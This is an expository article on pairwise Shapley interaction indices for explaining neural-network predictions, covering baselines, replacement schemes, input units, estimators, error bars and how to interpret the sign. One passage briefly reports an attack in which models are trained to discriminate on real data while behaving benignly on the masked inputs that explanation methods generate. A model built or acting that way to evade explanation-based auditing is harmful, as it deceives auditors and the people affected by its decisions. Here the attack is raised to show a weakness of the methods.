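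The choice of baseline can change the scale of a game. *TN-SHAP-G* reports an experiment on small graphs from the Mutagenicity dataset that replaced masked nodes with one of three vectors: the average over the graph's nodes, all zeros, or all ones. The standard deviation of the outputs over all masked versions of a graph was about 0.2 with the average and about 6.5 with ones. Since an index has the unit of the output, the sizes of pair scores from these two games aren't comparable. The experiment did not measure how often their signs differed.

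Domain knowledge can rule out some baselines. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, advises against using zero for quantities such as density and permeability, because zero is not a valid value for them. It uses the average over the sample instead. On the two problems where it compares these baselines, the choice made no meaningful difference to the explanations' faithfulness by its own measure, so an analyst can't count on a faithfulness score to pick the baseline.

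### Drawing the replacement from data

If no single value naturally represents a missing input, an analyst can average over many values. Marginal replacement keeps the inputs in S at their actual values, fills in the rest from a randomly drawn row of the dataset, runs the network, and averages the output over many draws. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 background rows, whereas a fixed baseline needs one run per set.

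Averaging the output over rows and using the average row as the baseline can give indices of opposite sign, even for a simple product. Suppose two columns have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the output is xᵢxⱼ, and the example has xᵢ = 0.5 and xⱼ = −0.5. With the mean as the baseline, the index is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. With marginal replacement, three of the four values stay the same, but v(∅) is the average product of the two columns, which is 0.8 instead of 0. The index becomes −0.25 + 0.8 = +0.55.

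The extra 0.8 appears because each draw takes both values from the same row. Some analysts instead draw each column independently, which removes the correlation and returns the index to −0.25. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated Shapley explanations based on independent draws the clearest of the variants they saw, though these draws also produce more impossible combinations of values. "We averaged over the training data" is therefore an incomplete description of the method, because it doesn't specify whether the values were drawn as whole rows or independently by column.

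Conditional replacement draws the missing inputs only from cases that match the inputs kept, so v(S) is the expected output given the values of the inputs in S. If the inputs kept include an age of 20, the missing job tenure comes from other 20-year-olds and is never 30 years.

Conditional replacement can produce an interaction in a network that has none. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always identical, like one column stored twice. For the example (1,1), the values are:

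| Inputs present | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1.5 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| I(1,2) | 0 | −1 |

Under conditional replacement, knowing x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1, so the second input adds nothing after the first. The index of −1 comes from this redundancy in the data, since the network only adds its inputs. For the example (0,0), the index is +1, because knowing either input now lowers the expected output below its average, and knowing the second again changes nothing.

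The inputs don't have to be identical. If their correlation is r, the conditional index at (1,1) is −r, so an additive network can receive a negative score (−0.3 when r is 0.3) or a positive one (+0.3 when r is −0.3).

Conversely, a correlation between inputs can cancel out a real interaction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example where v(S) is the share of an outcome's variance across a whole population that the inputs in S can predict. The outcome is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, and the two inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each input alone predicts half the variance and both together predict all of it, so the pair difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. These values would be the same if the inputs were independent and the product term were missing.

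### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the two sides as wanting explanations that are "true to the model" or "true to the data".

SHAP, the most widely used Shapley framework for explaining predictions, began with conditional replacement. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026), marginal replacement has since become dominant, and the most common software packages use it. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal replacement corresponds to an intervention, in which the analyst sets some inputs by hand and leaves the others to vary as they otherwise would. The SHAP researchers later adopted this reasoning.

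The strongest reason to prefer marginal replacement comes from networks that ignore an input. If the two inputs are still identical but the output is x₁ alone, then with marginal replacement x₂ has no effect in any context and the index is 0. With conditional replacement at (1,1), v(∅) is 0.5 and the other three values are 1, so the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. An auditor checking whether the network uses x₂ together with x₁ would get a nonzero answer even though the network never uses x₂. Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with four inputs, one of which was pure noise. When the correlations between the inputs were 0.9, conditional replacement gave the noise input as large an individual effect as the others.

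The objection to marginal replacement is that it runs the network on inputs that could never occur. In the example, half of the draws for v({1}) combine x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where training never constrained the output. Suppose a second network computes x₁ + x₂ + k(x₁ − x₂)², which matches the first on every real example because x₁ always equals x₂. Its marginal index at (1,1) is −k, which can take any value, positive or negative, while its conditional index is still −1. If training happened to produce the second network, its marginal index would depend entirely on its output on impossible inputs.

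Someone can also exploit this gap. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, so the explanations look harmless.

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs in principle, but for every subset of kept inputs, the analyst must estimate the distribution of the missing inputs given the kept ones. Researchers have used Gaussian models and trained generators for this. Any error in such a model affects the explanation, and for images or text, the generator may be as hard to check as the network under study.

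Much of the disagreement goes away once the analyst says what the score is for. To show that a network combines two inputs, the analyst needs a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, because a conditional score can be far from zero even when the network only adds their separate effects. To measure how much two inputs jointly reveal about the prediction, the analyst needs conditional replacement. Fixed baselines and marginal replacement can still produce impossible inputs, and the best available response is to look at some masked examples and try a second, more realistic replacement.

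*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tested how much the choice of replacement matters in practice, using random forests (collections of decision trees) rather than networks. It replaced marginal draws with draws from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar rows. On datasets about income and bicycle rentals, the resulting rankings of the inputs had a Kendall's τ of 0.55 to 0.70 with the marginal rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The share of the explanation due to interactions changed by at most 0.07, with the largest changes for strongly correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude. On synthetic data with correlated inputs, marginal draws identified the true interacting pair more accurately. The paper keeps marginal replacement as its default and recommends reporting results from both methods when inputs are strongly correlated.

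These results are some evidence that totals are stable, but they come from 20 predictions per dataset. A total can also stay stable while individual pairs change sign in opposite directions.

### Pixels, patches, tokens and words

Before masking anything, the analyst must decide what counts as one input. Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) use the phrase "raining cats and dogs", which one analyst might divide into words and another into tokens, with "rain" and "-ing" as separate inputs. They note that there is no universally accepted way to divide an example.

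The three-input game from the earlier sections shows how the division of inputs into players affects pair scores. Input a has an index of 1.5 with b and −0.5 with c. If the analyst merges b and c into one input, two players remain, and the index of a with the merged input is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. Input c, which interacts negatively with a on its own, is now part of an input that interacts positively with a. If the analyst merges a and b instead, that pair no longer has an index, because a and b are now one player.

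Merging two inputs can even change the score of a pair that includes neither of them. Suppose i and j have a pair difference of 1 when b and c are both masked or both present, and −3 when exactly one of them is present. With four separate inputs, the index of i and j is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−3) + 1/6 × (−3) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. Merging b and c removes the contexts in which only one of them is present, so the index becomes +1. If b and c are "rain" and "-ing", the original score is negative only because of runs in which the network received half a word.

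In images, finer units tend to create duplicates. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) considers two patches that carry nearly the same information, so each is worth m alone and the two together are also worth about m. It derives a negative interaction for them, which is about m − m − m = −m by the merged-player formula. A coarser grid might put both patches in one cell, leaving no pair to score.

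Coarse units also have drawbacks. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) notes that superpixels, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels, can split one visible structure or merge several, so it uses shapes extracted from the image as players instead. Computation also limits the choice of units. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid for their visualizations, which gives 256 inputs and 32,640 pairs. Treating every pixel of a 224 × 224 image as an input would give more than a billion pairs.

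The best unit is usually the smallest piece the analyst wants to make a claim about. For a claim about words, this means masking all the tokens of a word together. Scores for different units come from different games, so averaging the pixel scores within a patch does not give the patch score.

### What a report of a pair score must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the scores of single inputs. Several of its items apply directly to pairs, and the sign reversals above add some detail to them. A reader needs to know:

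- the example, the recorded output (logit, log-odds, probability or loss) and the class it refers to;
- what counts as one input, and which pieces the analyst masked together;
- the replacement, given either as the actual baseline value or as the dataset, the number of draws and whether the draws were joint, independent or conditional;
- for conditional draws, the model that generated them;
- the output with everything masked and with everything present, which gives the scale of the score and the starting point;
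- whether the sign stayed the same under at least one other reasonable output and replacement.

For a film review, a sufficient statement might be: "'Not' and 'good' have an index of −1.8 on the log-odds of the positive class, with whole words as inputs and the mask token as the baseline. The log-odds are 0.3 with every word masked and −2.1 for the full review. The index is also negative when we compute it on the probability and when we replace words with random words from other reviews."

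## Computing the index and knowing how far to trust the estimate

The analyst's choice of output, replacement and inputs fixes every v(S), and therefore every pairwise index. She can compute the indices exactly if there are few inputs, but otherwise has to estimate them from a small share of the masked runs. An estimate close to zero can easily have the wrong sign.

### Exact enumeration

Computing the indices exactly requires running the network once for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, storing the outputs, and applying the formula for I(i,j) to each pair. For twelve inputs, 4,096 runs are enough to compute all 66 pairwise indices.

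One set of runs is enough for every pair. Removing i and j from any subset leaves one context, so each stored output enters each pair's sum exactly once. Its sign is plus if the subset contains both i and j or neither, and minus if it contains only one.

With a fixed baseline, this procedure has no sampling error, but the number of model runs doubles with every added input. If the analyst averages each v(S) over 100 background rows, twelve inputs need 409,600 runs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* uses exhaustive runs as a reference only for games of up to 25 inputs, the largest of which have about 34 million subsets.

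### Sampling contexts for one pair

For larger games, the simplest estimator works on one pair at a time:

1. Draw a context size s from 0 to n − 2, each with equal probability.
2. Draw s of the other n − 2 inputs at random. These are the context S.
3. Run the network with S, with S and i, with S and j, and with S and both. If masked inputs take their values from background rows, draw a row and use it in all four runs.
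4. Compute the pair difference, repeat from step 1 with a new context, and average the results.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the index, because steps 1 and 2 draw each context with probability equal to its weight in the index.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. If an analyst instead keeps each of the other inputs with probability 1/2, she estimates the Banzhaf interaction index. In an image of 196 patches, about 95% of her contexts would contain between 83 and 111 patches, so she would almost never test the pair in a nearly complete or nearly empty image.

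Using the same background row in all four runs usually reduces the noise. Suppose the row's values add a random amount to the output, with a standard deviation of 1, and this amount is the same whether or not i and j are present. If all four runs share the row, this amount cancels in the pair difference. If each run has its own row, the four variances add to 4, so the noise in the pair difference has a standard deviation of 2. Sharing doesn't bias the estimate, because the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are correlated.

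Sharing a background row can also increase the noise when the row's values control the interaction. Suppose the output is z·xᵢ·xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are 1 when present and −1 when masked, and z comes from the background row and has a variance of 1. With a shared row, the pair difference is z + z + z + z = 4z, which has a variance of 16. With a separate, independently drawn row for each term, the variance is 4.

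The analyst can reduce computation further by following each context S with its complement, the context made of all the other inputs that S leaves out. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) analyse the same technique for single-input Shapley values in *PolySHAP* and prove that a standard regression estimator with complementary subsets gives exactly the values it would give if it also fitted a term for every pair of inputs.

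If the network has no Möbius terms beyond triples, the pair difference in S is m(ij) plus the sum of m(ijk) over every k in S. Averaging it with the pair difference in the complementary context gives m(ij) plus half the sum of m(ijk) over all other inputs k, which is I(i,j). Eight runs then give the exact index, however many inputs there are. Real networks also have higher-order terms, so some noise remains, and the analyst should treat each pair of complementary contexts as one draw when computing the error.

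### How many contexts a sign needs

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the pair differences divided by the square root of the number of contexts. Suppose the index is 0.05 and the pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across contexts. For the average to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error has to be 0.025, which takes (0.5/0.025)² = 400 contexts, or 1,600 forward passes at four per context.

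Even then, if the true index is exactly 0.05, sampling noise will push the estimate below the two-standard-error line about half the time, leaving the sign uncertain. For a 98% chance of clearing the line, the index has to be four standard errors from zero, which takes 1,600 contexts and 6,400 passes. An index half as large needs four times as many of each.

Sampling is a poor choice for small indices when the baseline is fixed and there are twelve inputs. Estimating three pairs at 1,600 passes each takes 4,800 passes, whereas running all 4,096 subsets takes fewer and gives the exact index for every pair.

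The standard error also does not measure how consistent the interaction is. More contexts make the average more precise, but the pair differences stay just as spread out, and in this example many of them are negative.

### Testing every pair

An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. If none of them interacted and the analyst tested each at the 5% level, about 955 would still appear to have a significant sign. If the errors were also independent, the most extreme estimate would typically lie about four standard errors from zero. Picking out the strongest pair and quoting its ordinary error bar is therefore misleading.

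The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 19,110 tests, an estimate has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero. In the example above, an index of 0.05 reaches this threshold at about 2,200 contexts, or 8,800 passes. Doing this for every pair would take about 169 million passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false signs among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting even one.

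### Using each run for every pair

Sampling separately for each pair wastes information, because every masked output enters the formula for every pair. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reviews two estimators that reuse each output for all pairs. SHAP-IQ samples subsets, multiplies each output by a weight that depends on the pair, and averages the results. SVARM-IQ does the same within groups of subsets that have the same size and contain the same members of the pair, which removes some of the noise.

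SHAP-IQ averages weighted outputs, whereas the pair-by-pair method averages differences between outputs. The drawback is that large outputs that would cancel within one context in the pair-by-pair method cancel in SHAP-IQ only on average over many samples. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves that, when every subset size is equally likely, the variance of the estimate for a pair is at most of the order of n times the square of the largest output, divided by the number of sampled subsets.

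KernelSHAP-IQ replaces averaging with regression. It approximates the output for a subset T as follows:

v(T) ≈ [sum of φ(i) for the inputs in T] − ½ [sum of I(i,j) for the pairs with exactly one member in T]

In the three-input game from the earlier sections, the Shapley value of b, used alone, predicts v(b) = 13/6, but the true output is 1. The subset {b} splits the pairs ab and bc, whose indices are 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting half the sum of these indices lowers the prediction to 7/6. Over all subsets, the largest error falls from 7/6 to 1/6.

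The method first estimates the Shapley values by regression, then fits the pair terms to the remainder. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with at least four inputs and suitable weights on the subsets, the best-fitting pair terms are exactly the pairwise indices. The estimates therefore converge to those indices as the number of sampled subsets grows. A simpler variant that fits everything in one regression is often more accurate with few runs, but its pair scores do not converge to the index.

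In the KernelSHAP-IQ paper's tests, the method had lower error than three sampling estimators on a small housing-price network with 8 inputs and on a bicycle-rental model with 12. On a language model reading 14 tokens, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were about equally accurate for pairs. The tests measured error against exact values, which enumeration can provide at these sizes. For 196 image patches, the regression has 19,110 unknown pair terms, so it needs at least that many masked images to determine them.

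### Proxy models

A proxy is a simpler model that predicts the network's output from which inputs are present. The analyst runs the network on a sample of masked inputs, fits the proxy to the results, and computes the proxy's indices instead of the network's.

ProxySHAP, the method from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, uses an ensemble of decision trees. Each leaf of a tree contributes a fixed number c when certain inputs are present and certain others are masked, so the leaf's pairwise indices have a closed formula. For example, a leaf adds c to the index of i and j if it requires only that both be present, and −c if it requires only that i be present and j masked. Summing over all the leaves gives the exact indices of the ensemble.

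These are still the indices of the trees. Because the index is linear, the network's index equals the proxy's index plus the index of the difference between the two models. ProxySHAP can estimate the index of that difference from the same runs with the SHAP-IQ method, which makes the result exact once the sample includes all subsets. With fewer runs, this correction adds noise and can make the estimate worse. The paper recommends it mainly for games with fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than n. In medium-sized games, that meant more than 10,000 runs.

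Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ and an earlier tree-based method, ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The comparison may favor ProxySHAP because many of the tabular models were themselves tree ensembles, which a tree proxy can approximate easily, but the advantage persisted on networks for images, text and graphs. On CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, the correction made the computation about ten times slower and didn't improve the explanations, though that test used a Banzhaf-type index.

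Without the correction, a tree proxy gives a pair a nonzero index only if both inputs appear on the same path from the root of a tree to a leaf. A zero can therefore mean that the trees did not capture the interaction.

### Tensor networks

A tensor network stores a very large table of numbers as a set of small linked arrays. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) fits one to a neural network's behaviour around an example. To compute a pair's index, the method evaluates the fitted model four times at each of n − 1 probe points, then solves a system of linear equations for the sum of the pair differences at each context size. Multiplying each sum by the index's weight for that size and adding the results gives the pair's exact index in the fitted model.

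The method, TN-SHAP, was tested on small networks with eight to ten inputs, for which exact indices could also be computed. The table shows the results on a diabetes dataset. Cosine similarity is 1 when the estimated scores are proportional to the exact ones and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Runs of the network | Single inputs | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN-SHAP | about 250 per group of 100 similar examples | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 |
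| KernelSHAP-IQ | 100 per example | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 1,000 per example | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 |

TN-SHAP took about 4 milliseconds per example to compute the pair scores, or 69 including its share of the training time, while KernelSHAP-IQ took 633 with 1,000 runs. The two methods had similar accuracy, but neither was accurate on pairs here, even though both were almost perfect on single inputs. Good Shapley values are therefore not evidence of good pair scores. Since ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets, computing the exact indices would have taken only slightly more runs than KernelSHAP-IQ used.

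*TN-SHAP-G*, the version for graphs, does much better. It links the arrays in the same pattern as the graph's nodes, and reaches a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.97 for pairs on small graphs. Training takes most of the time. In the paper's own comparison on 20 molecular graphs, one explanation took 198 seconds on average, against 12 for the rival method GraphSHAP-IQ. When the same graph was queried 50 times, *TN-SHAP-G* was faster on 17 of the 20 graphs. A faster training set-up lowered the break-even point to about five queries.

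Both papers bound the error. If the fitted model is within ε of the network on every masked input, each pairwise index is within 4ε, because the pair difference combines four outputs. To guarantee the sign of an index of 0.05, the fitted model would have to be within 0.0125 of the network on every masked input. The usual measure of fit, R² on masked inputs held out from training, is an average, so it cannot guarantee this. *TN-SHAP-G* finds that R² tracks the accuracy of pair scores well during training, but warns that interaction scores can lose accuracy even when R² is high.

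### Sparse methods for long texts

A 256-word film review has 32,640 pairs of words and far too many larger groups to list. Sparse methods assume that only a few of these groups matter and try to find them without checking each one.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe the output with Fourier coefficients, one for each set of inputs. The coefficient F(T) is half the difference between the average output when an even number of T's members are present and the average when an odd number are. For a and b in the three-input game, these averages are 2 and 5/4, so F(ab) = 3/8. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give the conversion to the Shapley interaction index, which for a pair is

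I(i,j) = 4 Σ F(T) / (|T| − 1), over sets T of even size that contain both i and j

In the game, only ab qualifies, and 4 × 3/8 = 1.5, as before.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into groups and each measurement gives the sum of one group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX repeats the runs with the masks altered according to an error-correcting code. Each alteration keeps or flips a coefficient's sign depending on which inputs are in the coefficient's set, so the pattern of signs identifies that set.

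SPEX works for up to about 1,000 inputs, and predicts a language model's outputs on masked text up to 20% better than methods that score only single inputs. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such human annotations are lists with no information about how the items combine, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right text but not that it found the right interaction. The paper also notes that the tests covered only a handful of datasets.

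SPEX also needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 inputs, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the coefficients are not sparse. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it also assumes that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subsets one input smaller than a strong interaction were also among the strongest coefficients. Decision trees find such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the masked outputs and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

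According to Butler and colleagues, this gives equally faithful explanations with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell less, by a factor of about three on a small language model and five on CLIP. The trees performed poorly in simulations that had five-input interactions but no smaller interactions among the same inputs.

Butler and colleagues find that about 200 coefficients are enough to reproduce the outputs well. But a model with 200 coefficients gives most of the 32,640 pairs an index of exactly zero, which means only that those pairs fell below the cut-off.

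The other concerns the masks, which Butler and colleagues draw uniformly from all subsets, both to fit the model and to test it. With 256 words, about 95% of such masks keep between 112 and 144 words, yet contexts of those sizes carry only about 13% of the weight in the Shapley interaction index. For the remaining weight, the estimate relies on the fitted model's predictions for texts that are much more or less complete than those it was fitted on. An analyst who wants this index should also check the fit on masks drawn with every size equally likely.

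### What shapiq offers

The Python package shapiq includes most of these methods. Its documentation lists SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, permutation sampling, SPEX, ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP, and KernelSHAP-IQ with its simpler variant. The package can also compute exact values. Its introductory example uses a model with 8 inputs and a budget of 256 runs, which is enough to cover every subset, so the output is labeled "estimated=False".

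Several settings affect what the scores mean. This article's index is named "SII" in the package, but the introductory example uses "k-SII" with groups of up to four. The k-SII pair scores equal the pairwise index only when the maximum group size is two. ProxySHAP's correction is off by default. With marginal replacement, the package draws 100 background rows by default, and version 1.8.0, released on 20 October 2026, added a warning about this.

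That version also fixed errors that could affect published scores. ProxySPEX had applied the k-SII conversion twice, and the marginal method had computed the fully masked output from the whole dataset but the other outputs from a subsample. If v(∅) is off by δ because it comes from different rows than the other outputs, the index of every pair shifts by δ/(n − 1), because the empty context has weight 1/(n − 1). A report of pair scores should therefore state the package version as well as the estimator and the number of runs.

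### Errors from contexts, backgrounds and surrogates

The standard error from sampled contexts measures only part of the estimate's error. If the analyst draws 100 background rows once and reuses them in every context, the estimate converges to the index for those 100 rows as she samples more contexts. That index may differ from the index for the whole dataset, and even enumerating every context doesn't remove the difference.

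Suppose the index computed with a single background row varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 rows, the standard error is 0.05, as large as the index in the earlier example. Running more contexts with the same rows would not settle the index's sign, and she would need 400 rows to put the index two standard errors from zero. She can estimate this error by splitting the 100 rows into ten groups of ten, computing the index for each group, and dividing the standard deviation of the ten results by √10. Drawing a fresh row for each context is simpler, because the spread of the pair differences then reflects the error from both contexts and rows. A fixed baseline has no background error.

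The error of a surrogate, such as a tree ensemble or a tensor network, is harder to see because a fitted surrogate gives the same index every time, even when that index is wrong. Refitting the surrogate on new masks shows how much the index depends on the sample, but every refit may miss the same interaction.

The safest use of a surrogate is to choose which pairs to test on the network itself. Testing ten shortlisted pairs instead of every pair lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 4.7 standard errors to 2.8. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an index of 0.05 reaches the lower threshold at about 790 contexts, so testing all ten pairs takes about 31,500 passes instead of 169 million. The contexts must be new, because the runs that put a pair on the shortlist tend to exaggerate its score.

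The surrogate can also reduce the number of contexts these tests need. In each new context, the analyst subtracts the surrogate's pair difference from the network's, then averages these gaps across contexts. Adding this average to the surrogate's exact index gives an unbiased estimate of the network's index. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, she needs 16 contexts rather than 400 to put an index of 0.05 two standard errors from zero. With so few contexts the standard error is itself uncertain, so it is worth running more. If the surrogate is poor, the gap will vary widely and the error bar will be wider.

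## Deciding from the sign whether two inputs cooperate or conflict

Papers interpret the sign of an interaction index in different ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, two inputs with a positive index cooperate to raise the output, and two with a negative index have an adversarial effect. *MultiSHAP* (2025), a method for networks that combine images and text, calls positive pairs synergistic and negative pairs suppressive, and takes suppression to indicate "conflict or redundancy". *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) describes positive pairs as complementary and negative pairs as redundant, and Fumagalli and colleagues also associate a negative value with redundancy. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, are more cautious, and say the sign shows whether two inputs amplify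 or diminish each other's effects.

These descriptions roughly match for positive values but not for negative ones. The difference matters because deleting one of two redundant words in a review leaves the score about the same, while deleting one of two conflicting words can change it a lot.

### When the usual reading is correct

This reading of the sign comes from game theory and from decisions with several criteria. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two players who are worth little separately but a lot together, and so have a strong interest in cooperating. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) considers someone judging an option on two criteria. The interaction is positive if both criteria have to be satisfactory, which makes them complementary, and negative if either one is enough, which makes them substitutes.

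In such decisions, satisfying one more criterion normally doesn't make an option worse. If it never does, we can prove that this reading of the sign is correct. Suppose that in some context i adds A when j is masked, j adds C when i is masked, and the two together add A + C − L, where L is positive. The pair difference is then −L. Adding j when i is already present changes the output by C − L, which by assumption is not negative, so C is at least L. Input i loses L of its effect when j is present, and j adds at least L without i, so the two are redundant. If the pair difference is positive instead, each input has a zero or positive effect alone and a larger one when the other is present, which is amplification.

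Neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Many words lower the score of a film review, and some raise it in one sentence and lower it in another. Without the condition, the sign of a pair difference shows only whether the joint effect of two inputs is above or below the sum of their separate effects.

### Four small cases

Suppose a network has only two inputs and outputs 0 when both are masked. Because there are only two inputs, the pair difference is also the index.

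| Case | v(i) | v(j) | v(both) | Sum of separate effects | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: only both together raise the output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR: either one raises the output by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Either one lowers the output by 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| i is "good", j is "not" | 2 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

The AND and OR cases fit the usual reading. In the third case, i and j could be "dull" and "boring". Either word alone lowers the score by 1, and adding the other changes nothing further, so they are just as redundant as the inputs in the OR case. But their index is +1, the same as for AND, because their joint effect of −1 is greater than the sum of their separate effects, −2. Someone who relied on the usual reading would report that "dull" and "boring" cooperate to raise the output, although neither word ever raises it.

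The third case is the OR case with the output multiplied by −1. Switching from the "positive review" score to the "negative review" score likewise reverses the sign of every index, but it does not change whether two words duplicate each other. The sign alone therefore cannot show whether two inputs are redundant.

In the fourth case, "good" raises the score by 2 when "not" is masked but lowers it by 1.5, from −0.5 to −2, when "not" is present, which is a reversal. "Not" lowers the score by 0.5 when "good" is masked and by 4 when "good" is present, which is amplification. The two inputs in a pair can therefore need different labels, even though both comparisons give the same index (−1.5 − 2 = −4 + 0.5 = −3.5).

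The index can also be positive when two inputs reverse each other's effects. Fumagalli and colleagues show a film review in which the interaction of "never" and "forget" contributes strongly to a positive sentiment score. If, for example, each word alone lowered the score by 0.5 and the two together raised it by 1, the index would be +2, and each word's effect would change from −0.5 to +1.5 when the other was present.

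The direction of an input's separate effect determines which sign goes with which relationship:

| What j does to the effect of i | i raises the output when j is masked | i lowers the output when j is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it (amplification) | positive index | negative index |
| Weakens it or switches it off (redundancy or gating) | negative index | positive index |
| Changes its direction (reversal) | negative index | positive index |

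If input i has no effect while input j is masked, the index equals i's effect when j is present, so it is positive if i then raises the output and negative if i lowers it.

The index measures how much one input changes the other's effect, so its sign does not show whether two inputs conflict in the usual sense, where one raises the output and the other lowers it. If "charming" always adds 2 to a score and "slow" always subtracts 2, their index is 0 because neither changes what the other does. "Excellent" and "superb" both support a positive verdict but may have a negative index, because after one of them the score has little room left to rise.

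### Redundancy and gating with the same score

A negative index does not show whether the second input replaces the first input's effect or blocks it, even when the first input is known to raise the output on its own. *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, by Sejong Oh, gives an example in which these two mechanisms have the same index.

Suppose a bank's model uses income and savings, which are independent and each equally likely to be high or low. One version of the model approves anyone with high income or high savings, and the other requires both. An analyst explains the first version's decision for an applicant with high income and high savings, and the second version's decision for an applicant with high income and low savings. She masks an input by averaging the model's output over that input's possible values.

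| | OR, both high | AND, income high, savings low |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both masked | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Output with income only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with savings only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of income, savings masked | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Effect of income, savings present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of savings, income masked | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Index | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In both cases, income raises the chance of approval by 0.25 when savings are masked and has no effect when they are present. The first applicant doesn't need the income because her savings are enough, while the second applicant's savings are too low for income to help. Confusing the two mechanisms would lead to bad advice, since more savings would get the second applicant approved but do nothing for the first. Only the separate effect of savings distinguishes the cases. It is +0.25 when savings substitute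 for income and −0.25 when they keep income from helping.

The paper then tested whether interaction scores could identify such mechanisms in trained models. It fitted random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks to data from functions with known logic, including AND, OR, the larger of two inputs, and an input that counts only when another exceeds a threshold. Each function's logic determined whether the correct label for one chosen input was amplified, redundant, gated, reversed or standalone (not interacting). The paper computed exact pairwise indices and converted them to labels using different amounts of additional information.

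| Information used | Overall accuracy, range over three model types | Gated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input's own score and its pair score | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the direction of the summed scores of all other inputs | 0.88–0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Also the identity of the true partner and the direction of its own score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The rule in the top row, which the paper calls "sign only", also uses the input's own score. This is why the rule identified amplified, reversed and standalone inputs almost perfectly. A rule that used only the sign of the index would do worse.

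The zeros result from the test's design, since the rule can't distinguish redundant from gated inputs and the test gave no credit for narrowing the answer to those two labels. Guessing between them would be right about half the time, and because these inputs made up half of the test cases, it would have raised overall accuracy to about 0.75. Adding the effect of the remaining inputs still improves accuracy well beyond that, and it requires no new runs of the model because the same calculation produces the other inputs' scores.

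The information is missing even when the estimates are accurate. A separate test in the paper measured how well interaction scores recover known pairs. The data came from functions of eight inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, and the measure was the share of true pairs among the top k scores for an example, where k is the number of true pairs. The pairwise index reached 1.00 on the true function and 0.94 to 0.95 on trained models. Where a formula gave the correct sign, the index agreed with it in 98% of cases on the neural networks. An analyst would therefore usually have found the right pair and the right sign, but still not have known whether one input replaced the other or blocked it.

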